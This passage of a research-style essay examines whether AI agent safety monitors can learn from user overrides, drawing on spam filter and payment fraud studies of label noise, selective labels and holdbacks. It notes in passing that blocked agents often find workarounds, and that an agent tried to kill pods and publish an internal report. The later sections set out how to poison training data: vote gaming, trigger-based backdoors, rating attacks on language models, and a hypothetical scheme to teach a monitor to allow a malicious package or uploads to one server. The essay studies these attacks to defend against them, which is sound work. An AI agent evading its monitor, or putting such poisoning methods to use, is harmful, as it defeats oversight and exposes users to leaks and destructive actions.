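| Source of labels | Dangerous cases labeled safe (a) | Harmless cases labeled dangerous (b) | Certainly dangerous cases labeled dangerous (1 − a) |
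|---|---|---|---|
| SpamOrHam votes | 4.2% | 10.5% | 95.8% |
| Korean physicians' responses to drug alerts | 54% | 4% | 46% |
| Approvals of coding agents' commands | 86.4% | 3% | 13.6% |

A spam filter trained on these votes can keep its 50% threshold almost unchanged. A filter that works well despite spam voters' mistakes might therefore still fail when trained on labels from overrides, where users may mislabel most of the dangerous cases.

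### How much the errors harm spam filters

Even these modest error rates damaged good filters. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that noisy feedback could harm or even break the best filters of the time, including recent winners of the TREC tests. They also found that mistakes made by real people did more harm than labels flipped at random. Their remedies worked well against random errors but much less well against real ones, and none came close to the performance of filters given accurate labels.

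Cormack and Kołcz give figures for several of the same kinds of filter. They trained filters on SpamOrHam votes, of which about 7% were wrong, and measured their errors against the TREC labels:

| Type of filter | Error rate, standard version | Error rate, noise-resistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.99% | 1.82% |
| Logistic regression | 4.27% | 2.13% |

The standard support vector machine made almost as many errors as its training labels contained. The noise-resistant versions fit individual examples less closely or learn more slowly, so a single wrong label has less influence. They removed more than half of the errors. Still, logistic regression trained on accurate labels had an error rate below 0.5% on the same collection.

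Cormack later doubted one of the 2008 findings. In the 2009 paper, he and Kołcz argue that real mistakes may do no more harm than random ones, and that errors in the test labels had made the best filter in the earlier study look worse than it was. They built new test labels by combining the classifications of all the filters. Against those labels, the error rate of the noise-resistant support vector machine fell from 1.82% to 0.85%, the lowest of the 17 filters.

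That argument is weaker for safety monitors because Cormack and Kołcz define the correct label as the majority opinion of all potential voters, so a phishing message that fools most people counts as legitimate mail. That definition may suit marketing emails, where the recipient's wishes largely decide what counts as spam, but a dangerous action remains dangerous even if most users think it is safe. Cormack and Kołcz also acknowledge that their combined labels may reflect "group think" among the filters, which all judge messages by their text.

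*Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* shows more directly why the pattern of errors matters. Cormack and Mojdeh trained new filters on the verdicts of existing ones, without human labels. They predicted that a new filter would outperform the existing filter if that filter's errors looked random to it, and copy the errors if they followed a pattern it could learn.

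A commercial filter that recognized near-copies of messages people had already reported missed 6.64% of spam. Naive Bayes, a simple method trained only on that filter's verdicts, missed 0.29% while blocking the same share of legitimate mail. Logistic regression, trained on the same verdicts, missed 5.98% because it had learned to reproduce the commercial filter's mistakes. Both methods did worse than the filter they learned from when that filter was SpamAssassin, which relied partly on patterns in the text, which a new filter can learn easily. In a different mail stream, SpamAssassin missed 16.7% of spam, naive Bayes missed 18.9%, and logistic regression missed 31.4%.

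In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack found that filters using at most 64 features of a message often tolerated human labeling errors better than filters using millions. On two of three collections, several small filters beat a support vector machine that used every feature. They attribute this to the small filters' limited ability to fit the noise. Modern agent monitors are language models, which can learn far subtler patterns than any of these filters. If users habitually override blocks on a familiar software package, a language model trained on their labels could easily learn their misplaced trust in it.

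### Cleaning the labels

Developers can also try to remove wrong labels before training. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, discarded examples whose labels conflicted with the predictions of classifiers trained on the same data. This improved accuracy on data with labeling errors, and in their tests keeping bad examples did more harm than discarding good ones. But when the data were too noisy, the method could not separate good labels from bad.

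Labels from approvals would probably be too noisy to clean. If 100 users saw the same dangerous command and 86 approved it, a cleaning method would treat the 14 correct "dangerous" labels as mistakes and delete them.

A developer could instead exclude unreliable users, but that has a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing low-quality annotators from datasets on subjective questions. The methods often removed people who honestly disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, and beyond that every method made the average label less accurate. Most low-quality annotators were statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones, and the rest tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly. A method that removes erratic users would therefore keep the labels of a user who overrides every block, because they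 are consistent, and might exclude a careful user who refuses an action that everyone else accepts.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A filter can learn to be more accurate than its training labels, as the noise-resistant spam filters did. But wrong labels in the test set prevent the developer from measuring how accurate the filter is. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, tested on labels that are 6% wrong. If the filter and the labels are never wrong about the same message, the filter disagrees with 6.5% of the labels. If every message the filter gets wrong is also mislabeled, it disagrees with only 5.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can disagree with anywhere from 5% to 7% of the labels, so the worse filter may get the better score.

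The risk is greatest when developers train and test a filter on labels from the same users. A filter that copies those users' mistakes matches the test labels even where they are wrong, so it looks more accurate than it is. Cormack and Kołcz conclude that developers can train on users' labels, errors included, but should measure performance with more accurate ones. Outside spam filtering, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examined ten widely used test sets for images, text and audio, and similarly warns that naturally occurring label errors can mislead developers about which model is best.

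Testing an agent monitor against user decisions could favor a version that blocks nothing. Going by the approval figures, users shown 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, would reject about 300 harmless commands and approve about 9 dangerous ones. A perfect monitor, which blocks only the 10 dangerous commands, would disagree with the users about 308 times. A monitor that allows everything would disagree about 301 times and score better.

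Reviewers don't need to label all 10,000 commands to avoid this mistake. To compare two spam filters, Cormack and Kołcz look only at the messages on which the filters disagree and ask an independent judge which one was right. The judge only needs to be right more often than chance. For two versions of a monitor, the judge would review the actions that one version blocks and the other allows. Ordinary users, who approve most dangerous commands, would be poor judges of those cases. A qualified reviewer could tell which version is better from a small number of them, but would need a wider sample to estimate how many dangerous actions both versions miss.

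## Which cases never get a label, and how payment fraud systems deal with them

Overrides can't show how many dangerous actions a monitor misses, because a user can only override an action that the monitor has blocked. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With auto mode's published error rates, it misses 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones:

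| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless | about 400 | about 99,500 |

Users can override any of the 483 blocks, but the 17 misses run without interruption, so they can never produce an override. This is selection bias, the distortion that occurs when the cases that get labels differ systematically from those that do not.

If reviewers checked all 483 blocks, they would find that about 83% were false positives, but they would not learn the miss rate. If there had been 1,000 dangerous actions and the monitor had caught the same 83, the miss rate would be 92%, but the blocks and overrides would look the same.

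### Which blocks and misses come to light

Many blocks never get a label either. About 10% of recent sessions at Gusto included at least one block, according to Anthropic, but a blocked agent usually finds another way without asking anyone. In OpenAI's small snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user after only three of seven denials. At that rate, users would be asked about roughly 207 of the 483 blocks. When Claude Code runs without an interactive interface, there is no user to ask, so repeated blocks end the process.

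Developers probably get labels mainly for blocks that the agent can't easily work around. If the monitor blocks an upload and the agent saves the file locally instead, the user may never find out, but if the task requires that upload, the agent has to ask the user. The developer may therefore not hear about false positives that only made the agent's work slower or worse.

Reporting a false positive also takes effort and brings the user little immediate benefit, so reports probably come mostly from heavy users and people annoyed by a block. Privacy choices narrow the sample further. When Anthropic regraded flagged sessions for harm, it used only sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code may be less willing to opt in, and monitors are especially likely to lack context about their private infrastructure.

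A miss can still get a label if someone discovers the harm. A developer will notice a deleted branch the next time they need it, but a leaked access token may cause no visible damage for months, and its owner may never trace the leak to an agent. Labeled misses will therefore tend to involve quick and obvious harm. This also affects the 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's 52 test cases exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

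### Selective labels and one-sided feedback

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whether the decision-maker ever sees the outcome. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge grants bail, and a bank can find out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends the money.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a simple example that retraining on the visible outcomes can make a model worse. In a loan version of the example, every applicant would repay, and 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The model has one adjustable number, which cannot go below zero. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for group B and lowers it by the same amount for group A. If the bank knew everyone's outcome, the best setting would be zero, which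 treats the groups alike. At any higher setting, the bank lends only to group B. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum, where the model is as wrong about group A as it can be. More data from the same process would not help, because the bank never lends to group A.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail here. If a bank has rejected every applicant of a certain kind, it has no outcomes for them to reweight. The paper proposes filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree. A monitor's developer could similarly label an action "dangerous" if every expert would block it, without waiting to see what it does.

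Differences between decision-makers can also help with missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge may detain a defendant whom another would release. Two versions of a monitor could provide a similar comparison, since a command that one version blocks may run under the other. The developer would need to assign users to the versions at random so that both handled similar work. Even then, there would be no outcomes for commands that both versions block.

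Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) studies the same problem in filters that learn continuously. Users who never check messages marked as spam correct the filter when it delivers spam but never when it hides legitimate mail. Simple learners that adjust only after a mistake can fail badly under these conditions, because every correction pushes them toward hiding more mail. Overrides instead push a monitor toward allowing more, because users correct it only for blocking too much. Sculley found that learners performed better if they also adjusted after correct decisions that were close calls. But that requires labels for some of the uncertain cases, and overrides provide none for the actions a monitor allows.

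The gap therefore falls in different places in different systems:

| System | Labels for blocked cases | Labels for allowed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud model | None | Cardholders' disputes, often weeks later |
| Spam filter | Only if users check the spam folder | Users' spam reports |
| Agent monitor that learns from overrides | Overrides and false positive reports | None, unless someone discovers harm |

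Fraud teams eventually learn about many of the frauds they miss, but not about the legitimate payments they block. User overrides leave a monitor's developer with the opposite problem, because they reveal false positives but not misses. Methods from payment fraud can still help, but the developer has to apply them to the actions the monitor allows as well as those it blocks.

### How Stripe's fraud model got worse

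When the payments company Stripe blocks a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so Stripe never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Michael Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes the consequences through a simplified account in which Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September 2013, tested it on October's payments, and then blocked every payment with a risk score above 50. It left the last two months out of the data because cardholders may take that long to notice a fraudulent charge.

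A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same method, features and amount of data. It performed much worse, first in testing and then on live payments. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so that fraud was missing from the second model's training data. Manapat wrote in the abstract for an earlier talk of the same title that the remaining fraud is mostly the kind the old model failed to catch, so the new model becomes biased toward detecting that kind. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat said that this did not explain such a large drop in performance.

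Training an agent monitor only on actions that ran would create the same problem. If the old monitor reliably blocked uploads of secrets, the new training data would contain hardly any. Adding overrides could make this worse, because the only uploads of secrets in the data would then be those that users had let through, all labeled "safe".

### Stripe's holdback

Stripe addressed this with a holdback, a small random share of cases that it handled contrary to the model's output so it could see their true outcome. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers. Of 1,000,000 payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe would normally block them all, but it lets a random 5% through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent.

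Each released payment represents 20 that the model wanted to block, so the 4,000 frauds stand for about 80,000. Stripe can now estimate the model's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) and its recall (the share of all fraud that it catches):

precision = 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.80

recall = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89

The estimated miss rate is therefore 11%. To train the next model, Stripe leaves out the payments that stayed blocked and gives each released payment a weight of 20. This approximates the mix of payments that would exist if Stripe had never blocked any.

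Releasing the same 5% at every score wastes money. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through is costly and teaches Stripe little, while at 51 the model is unsure. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Stripe then weights each payment by the inverse of its chance of going through:

weight = 1 ÷ probability that Stripe allows the payment

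Manapat works through a tiny example with four payments whose outcomes Stripe has seen:

| Score | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 5 | Fraud |

A threshold of 50 blocks a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged. Stripe can test any number of thresholds or new models on the same records without releasing more payments.

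The estimates are valid only if the cases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Stripe has to release or block the whole payment session. Agents also retry after a block, so a developer using a holdback would need to treat a chain of attempts as one case.

Rare releases can also make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Releasing more payments would steady the estimates but let through more fraud. Manapat suggests treating the fraud losses from these releases as a budget, such as $10,000 a month.

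### Fast labels and slow labels

Card fraud teams also have to combine labels that arrive at different speeds. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. A classifier flags the most suspicious transactions, and investigators call the cardholders to find out which are genuine. These labels arrive quickly but cover only a few cases. Most other labels come much later. A disputed transaction counts as fraud, although some people dispute genuine purchases. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, it counts as genuine by default.

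Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated a team that could check 100 cards a day and received all other labels after a week. They compared classifiers trained on different labels. The table gives results for 2014–2015, with the share of alerts that were really fraud and the chance that the classifier ranked a random fraud above a random genuine transaction:

| Labels used for training | Share of alerts that were fraud | Chance of ranking fraud higher |
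|---|---|---|
| Investigators' feedback only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Both, in one classifier | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| All recent labels without delay | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, produced the most accurate alerts. When a single classifier was trained on both, the investigators' labels had little influence because there were far fewer of them. Separate training also did better in the 2013 data, where it raised the share of correct alerts from 0.54 to 0.75.

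This supports keeping labels on blocked actions separate from labels on ordinary traffic, but it does not show that user overrides would be as useful as the investigators' feedback. The investigators verified each case with the cardholder and found both fraudulent and genuine transactions. Labels from qualified reviewers of an agent's blocked actions would be more like that feedback than overrides would.

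The classifier trained only on feedback was also the worst at ranking transactions overall, probably because it had learned almost entirely from suspicious cases. Overall ranking matters less for a fraud team that can check only 100 cards a day than for an agent monitor, which has to decide on every action it receives.

Reweighting the feedback did not fix the bias. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave less weight to transactions that were more likely to trigger an alert, to make the sample more like ordinary traffic. The share of correct alerts fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in the later dataset and from 0.73 to 0.59 in the earlier one, although the reweighted test also used a different version of the learning method. The riskiest transactions were the most likely to trigger an alert, so the correction reduced the influence of the frauds the classifier needed to learn from. Stripe's weights avoid part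 of this problem because Stripe releases blocked payments at random with known probabilities, so even the safest-looking ones have a chance of getting a label.

Delayed labels also make alerts less accurate, because spending habits and fraud methods change. The classifier with all recent labels and the one with only delayed labels used similar amounts of data, but the delayed labels were a week older. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 0.63 to 0.57 as a result. Agents' tools and tasks change too, and harm from an agent may take far longer than a week to surface. A developer who copied the rule that silence means "genuine" would label most unnoticed misses "safe".

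### What fraud systems do now

Stripe still changes the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure its models' performance and collect data for new ones, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*. It also asks merchants to refund and report payments they believe are fraudulent. Unlike overrides of an agent monitor, these reports can supply "dangerous" labels for cases the system allowed.

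Blocked payments can outnumber labeled ones at the online marketplace eBay. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud system on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes. They used a newer model's risk scores to infer which blocked payments were probably fraudulent. In tests on payments from April to July 2026, this improved precision, weighted by the money involved, by 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points over a version trained only on approved payments. But when the systems had to catch 90% of fraud, the version trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months.

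Qu and colleagues warn against treating the inferred labels as true. If the old system blocked payments for reasons that the newer model cannot detect, the inferred labels may carry over the old system's bias. The test does not show whether the inferred labels were right, because only approved payments have known outcomes. A developer who used a monitor's own scores to label blocked actions would take a similar risk. Spam filters trained on another filter's verdicts have been shown to copy that filter's mistakes.

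Other fraud researchers test only on the cases they can see. *SR-Fraud* (2026) evaluates its system on 16,140 payments that an earlier stage had allowed, including 813 confirmed frauds. Such a test can show how well a system catches fraud that gets past the earlier stage, but not what would happen if the system replaced that stage.

### Why a holdback is riskier for agents

Stripe's traffic resembles the example of 100,000 agent actions in some respects. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one in 1,000 payments was fraudulent and that Stripe wrongly blocked about 0.1% of legitimate payments. But the harm from releasing a fraudulent payment is limited to a known sum, which Stripe can set aside in advance, while an agent's action can cause harm that is irreversible and much harder to estimate in money.

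Anthropic's monitor once stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. It also blocked an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. A 5% holdback would give each such action a one in twenty chance of going ahead, and the people harmed might not know that the developer was running an experiment.

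A holdback of 5% would release about 24 of the 483 blocked actions, and about 4 of those would be dangerous. By chance, that number could easily be anywhere from 1 to 8. Multiplying it by 20 would give an estimate of 20 to 160 correct blocks, when the true number is 83. A developer with much more traffic would get a steadier estimate, but only by releasing more dangerous actions.

Releasing an action might not reveal whether it was harmful. Cardholders receive statements and have a financial reason to dispute charges they did not make. Users get no such statement when an agent leaks a password, so a dangerous release could look harmless for months.

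A developer could limit a holdback to actions that are easy to reverse, such as changes to a temporary file with a backup. This would help measure false positives among minor blocks but would provide no evidence about the blocks with the most serious consequences. For those, the developer needs a way to get a label without letting the action run.

### Reviewing a random sample

The developer can have experts review a random sample of blocked actions and another of allowed ones. The experts judge each action from its record, so the developer doesn't have to let blocked actions run or wait for harm to appear. But the record may lack a deciding fact, such as who owns a storage bucket, in which case the reviewer may have to ask the user's company.

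In the example, 100 randomly chosen blocks would include about 17 dangerous actions and 83 harmless ones, so reviewing blocks is efficient. Misses are much harder to find, since reviewers would have to check about 5,900 allowed actions for each one. If they checked 3,000 and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 allowed actions was dangerous, but there could still be about 100 misses. The monitor correctly blocked only 83 dangerous actions in total, so it could be missing more than half of all dangerous actions.

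A two-stage monitor makes missed dangerous actions easier to find. At auto mode's published rates, the second stage would release about 8,100 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones that the first stage had flagged, or one miss in about 780 actions. The other 7 misses would be among about 91,400 actions that the first stage did not flag, or roughly one in 14,000. Reviewers would therefore find misses about 18 times as fast by checking the actions that the second stage released. These figures depend on Anthropic's 52 dangerous cases, so the true ratio could be quite different.

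Reviewers would still need to sample actions that neither stage flagged, or they would never discover the dangers that both stages miss. They could then weight each reviewed action by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe does, but their estimate of the total miss rate would remain uncertain until they had checked many thousands of unflagged actions.

Research on insurance fraud supports reviewing some cases that look safe. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their model rates most suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports simulations in which a model that learned only from those claims could fail to find the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, but giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, appeared to correct this. The simulations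 used a simple statistical model, so they don't show how many reviews a language model would need.

Finding people to review random samples may be harder than working out the statistics. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected a similar idea for card fraud because investigators have to concentrate on the most suspicious transactions and would ignore requests to check ones that were probably genuine. A monitor's developer would have the same difficulty if the people who handle urgent incidents also had to review random samples. Giving the audits to separate reviewers, with time set aside for the work, would be safer.

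### Replaying actions and planting dangerous ones

A developer could also replay a blocked action in an isolated copy of the user's environment and observe the result. This could work well for a database command, since the copy would show which rows the command deleted. It would be less useful for an upload, where the danger depends on who controls the destination and whether the user is allowed to share the data. The copy would need realistic data and permissions, which many companies would be reluctant to provide. There seems to be no published test of this method for labeling an agent monitor's blocks.

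Planted cases, such as Anthropic's swapped permission prompts, have known outcomes. A developer can plant cases of every kind, including those users would never report, and measure the miss rate directly.

However, the result depends heavily on how the tester builds the cases. Auto mode's miss rate was 17% on real overeager actions and about a third of that on synthetic data leaks. In a staged test summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 81%. The test's 128 scenarios covered routine operations work, such as cleaning up branches and canceling jobs, and varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

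BestHub's reported rates imply that about 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code's earlier tiers let them through. Users had no classifier decision to override on those actions, and a developer who sampled only the classifier's verdicts would not find them either. Planted cases can expose such gaps and show whether a new version beats the old one on the same tests, but they can't establish the miss rate in real use, because nobody knows how closely they resemble the dangers that go unnoticed.

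### Polling randomly chosen users

Email providers have another way to get labels for cases that users would not report. Microsoft's patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes a system that takes a random sample of incoming mail before the filter can delete anything. Participating recipients, called "spam fighters", receive specially marked copies and vote on whether each message is spam. The sample includes messages that the filter has already classified as spam. Microsoft considered this better than relying on users to correct the filter's mistakes, which it called deficient.

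The patent's system can also limit how many messages it samples from each user and send test messages with known answers to identify users whose votes are unreliable. The sample may still exclude mail from blacklisted internet addresses. The patent describes a design and does not report how well it worked.

A monitor's developer could similarly ask randomly chosen users about recent actions, both blocked and allowed. The monitor's decisions would stand, so asking would not add risk. Because the developer would choose the cases, the sample would not depend on which users were annoyed enough to complain or whether the agent had found a workaround. Users could also label allowed actions as dangerous.

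But a random poll does not make users better at recognizing danger. Email recipients usually know whether they wanted a message, while Anthropic's paid testers approved 86.4% of plainly dangerous commands. If users judged past actions equally badly, asking them about every allowed action would identify only about 2 of the 17 misses. They may do better when the question doesn't interrupt their work, but nobody has tested this. Polls would probably be more useful for collecting facts the reviewers lack, such as who owns a storage bucket or whether a deleted job belonged to a colleague.

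## How users, insiders and injected content can falsify the labels

Wrong labels can come from careless or mistaken users, or from someone who mislabels examples on purpose so that a filter will let something through. Security researchers use the term poisoning for placing false examples or labels in training data to change what a model learns. There seems to be no public record of a poisoning attack on an agent monitor, so the evidence comes from experiments on language models and from email, where spammers have attacked filters this way for well over a decade.

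### Accounts that vote for their own spam

Anyone can open an account with a free email service and use it to label mail. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that spammers can use such accounts to train the provider's filter to accept their messages.

In one such case, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, who had already paid the company $2 million to settle an earlier spam case, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). An associate of Mizhen's argued that the new messages could not be spam, because many Hotmail users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Mizhen had probably created those users' accounts for that purpose. The false labels could therefore mislead people as well as the filter. A software vendor could likewise cite thousands of overrides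 to a monitor's developer as proof that its tool is harmless.

Spammers also voted from other people's accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers used bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. This "vote gaming" delayed filtering, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts, so the researchers developed one that grouped similar accounts. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Many stolen accounts have an ordinary history and a real owner, so a rule that trusts only long-standing customers would not exclude them.

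Gmail faced similar attacks years later. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. The article also recommends checking that feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before acting on it.

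An attacker could do the same to an agent monitor that learns from overrides. Suppose a criminal has published a software package that steals passwords, and monitors block agents from installing it. The criminal could open accounts with a coding agent, ask the agent to install the package, and override the block each time. If the developer labeled those overrides "safe" and trained on them, the next version of the monitor might let other people's agents install the package. Paid subscriptions would make this more expensive than voting on email, but the criminal could avoid that cost by using stolen accounts.

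Some cardholders have a more direct reason to give payment fraud systems false labels. A cardholder who disputes a genuine purchase may get the money back and keep the goods, and the fraud model gets a genuine payment labeled "fraud". An agent's user who overrides a monitor also benefits immediately, because the agent takes the action the user wanted. A monitor's developer can weaken that incentive by letting an override release the action without counting the override as a label.

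### Poisoning with correct labels

Some attacks work even when every label is correct. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned how strongly each word suggested spam. In their attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels it as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

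In one version, each message contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. When 101 such messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. When these messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained seven times as many words as all the original messages combined.

A narrower version of the attack blocks one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

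Both versions cause false positives, which can lead to misses. Nelson and colleagues point out that a user who loses enough legitimate mail will turn the filter off, and then all the spam gets through. An attacker could likewise try to make an agent monitor so obstructive that users disable it.

The researchers also tested a defense that measures the effect of each training message. They trained small filters on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared their errors on 50 others. After five repetitions, they rejected the message if it increased errors too much on average. The defense caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because the competitor's bid had not arrived yet, so the test mail contained nothing that the poisoned filter would get wrong.

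Attackers can also exploit training that uses automatic labels instead of human ones. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment by the security company Kaspersky on its own neural network, which quarantines suspicious mail. The network learns from the verdicts of Kaspersky's other spam filters. An attacker who wants to cut off a company's mail can send obvious spam with technical headers that imitate the company's. The filters correctly label it spam, and the network learns to treat the company's headers as a sign of spam.

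Once more than 5% of the training data was poisoned, the network strongly tended to quarantine the company's real mail. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would take over 5 million fakes, which Kaspersky would probably notice. When the fakes also carried a timestamp matching the network's release date, 0.1% was enough to affect mail sent on that date. Such a marker is called a trigger, and the hidden behavior it sets off is a backdoor. The network's overall accuracy barely changed in either attack, so an ordinary accuracy test before release would have missed both.

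Training a monitor on its own verdicts could expose a developer to a similar attack. A company could have agents run obviously malicious commands that mention a rival's software. The monitor would correctly block them, but training on those blocks might make the next version block the rival's software too.

### Feedback attacks on language models

SpamBayes counts words, but agent monitors are language models, so the email results might not apply to them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether one ordinary user could poison a chatbot by rating its answers. The model writes every answer, so the user can't write the training examples. But the user can tell the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then give a thumbs-up whenever the false statement appears.

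The researchers simulated this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterward it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. After another attack, the model switched off a security check on web connections in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

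The attack was much weaker when the model had to state an invented fact in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to teach it something new. If so, monitors would be more vulnerable, because they only choose between two verdicts they already give. Attacking a monitor is also easier because a user can ask an agent for the action they want the monitor to learn to allow.

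The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. According to the researchers, the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, and the ordinary ratings don't counteract them because they concern other subjects.

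This affects how a developer should limit each user's influence. If each user may supply up to 1% of the labels, one user can supply 100 in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 in a dataset of a million. A fixed limit does not rise as the dataset grows. If each account could contribute only three labels, an attacker would need 34 accounts to supply 100. However, Hillel and colleagues tested small open models, so 100 is not a reliable estimate of how many labels it would take to poison a commercial monitor.

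Honest labels can make poisoned ones more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The training data also included correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of those four digits, the classifier called them "7" 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4, all without the patch, to the training data raised that rate to 60.5%. Pictures without the patch were almost never affected.

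In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier could attribute the label "7" to either the patch or the digit. The honest pictures showed the same digits without the patch and with different labels, so the patch explained the "7" better. Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests from "Michael" with outdated bird names, and the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. When they added training examples that gave other users modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

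Suppose an attacker overrides many blocks on uploads to one outside server, and the developer labels all of those uploads "safe". Trained on those labels alone, a monitor might become slightly more lenient about uploads in general, or not change at all. If the developer adds examples of uploads to other outside servers, correctly labeled "dangerous", the server's name becomes the only difference between the two groups. The monitor could then learn to allow uploads to the attacker's server and still block the rest.

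Nobody has tested this effect on a monitor. Clarke and colleagues found that it requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and a trigger that is absent from the honest ones, and that unrelated honest data does not produce it. A developer can't simply prevent a monitor from learning this kind of exception, because the monitor would learn to trust a company's own storage bucket in the same way, so someone has to check who controls the destination. The result also means that labels that look harmless when tested separately, or with only a small sample of other data as in the SpamBayes defense, may become harmful once the developer combines them with the full dataset.

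Screening the text of the training data is unlikely to help much. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran two automated screens on sets of training texts containing false facts, some of which made models misaligned. Neither screen flagged more than 2.25% of the texts in any set, although both flagged most examples of plainly harmful medical or financial advice. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. False overrides are even harder to screen for, because the text of an upload command is the same whether the label "safe" is true or false.

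### Insiders and small organizations

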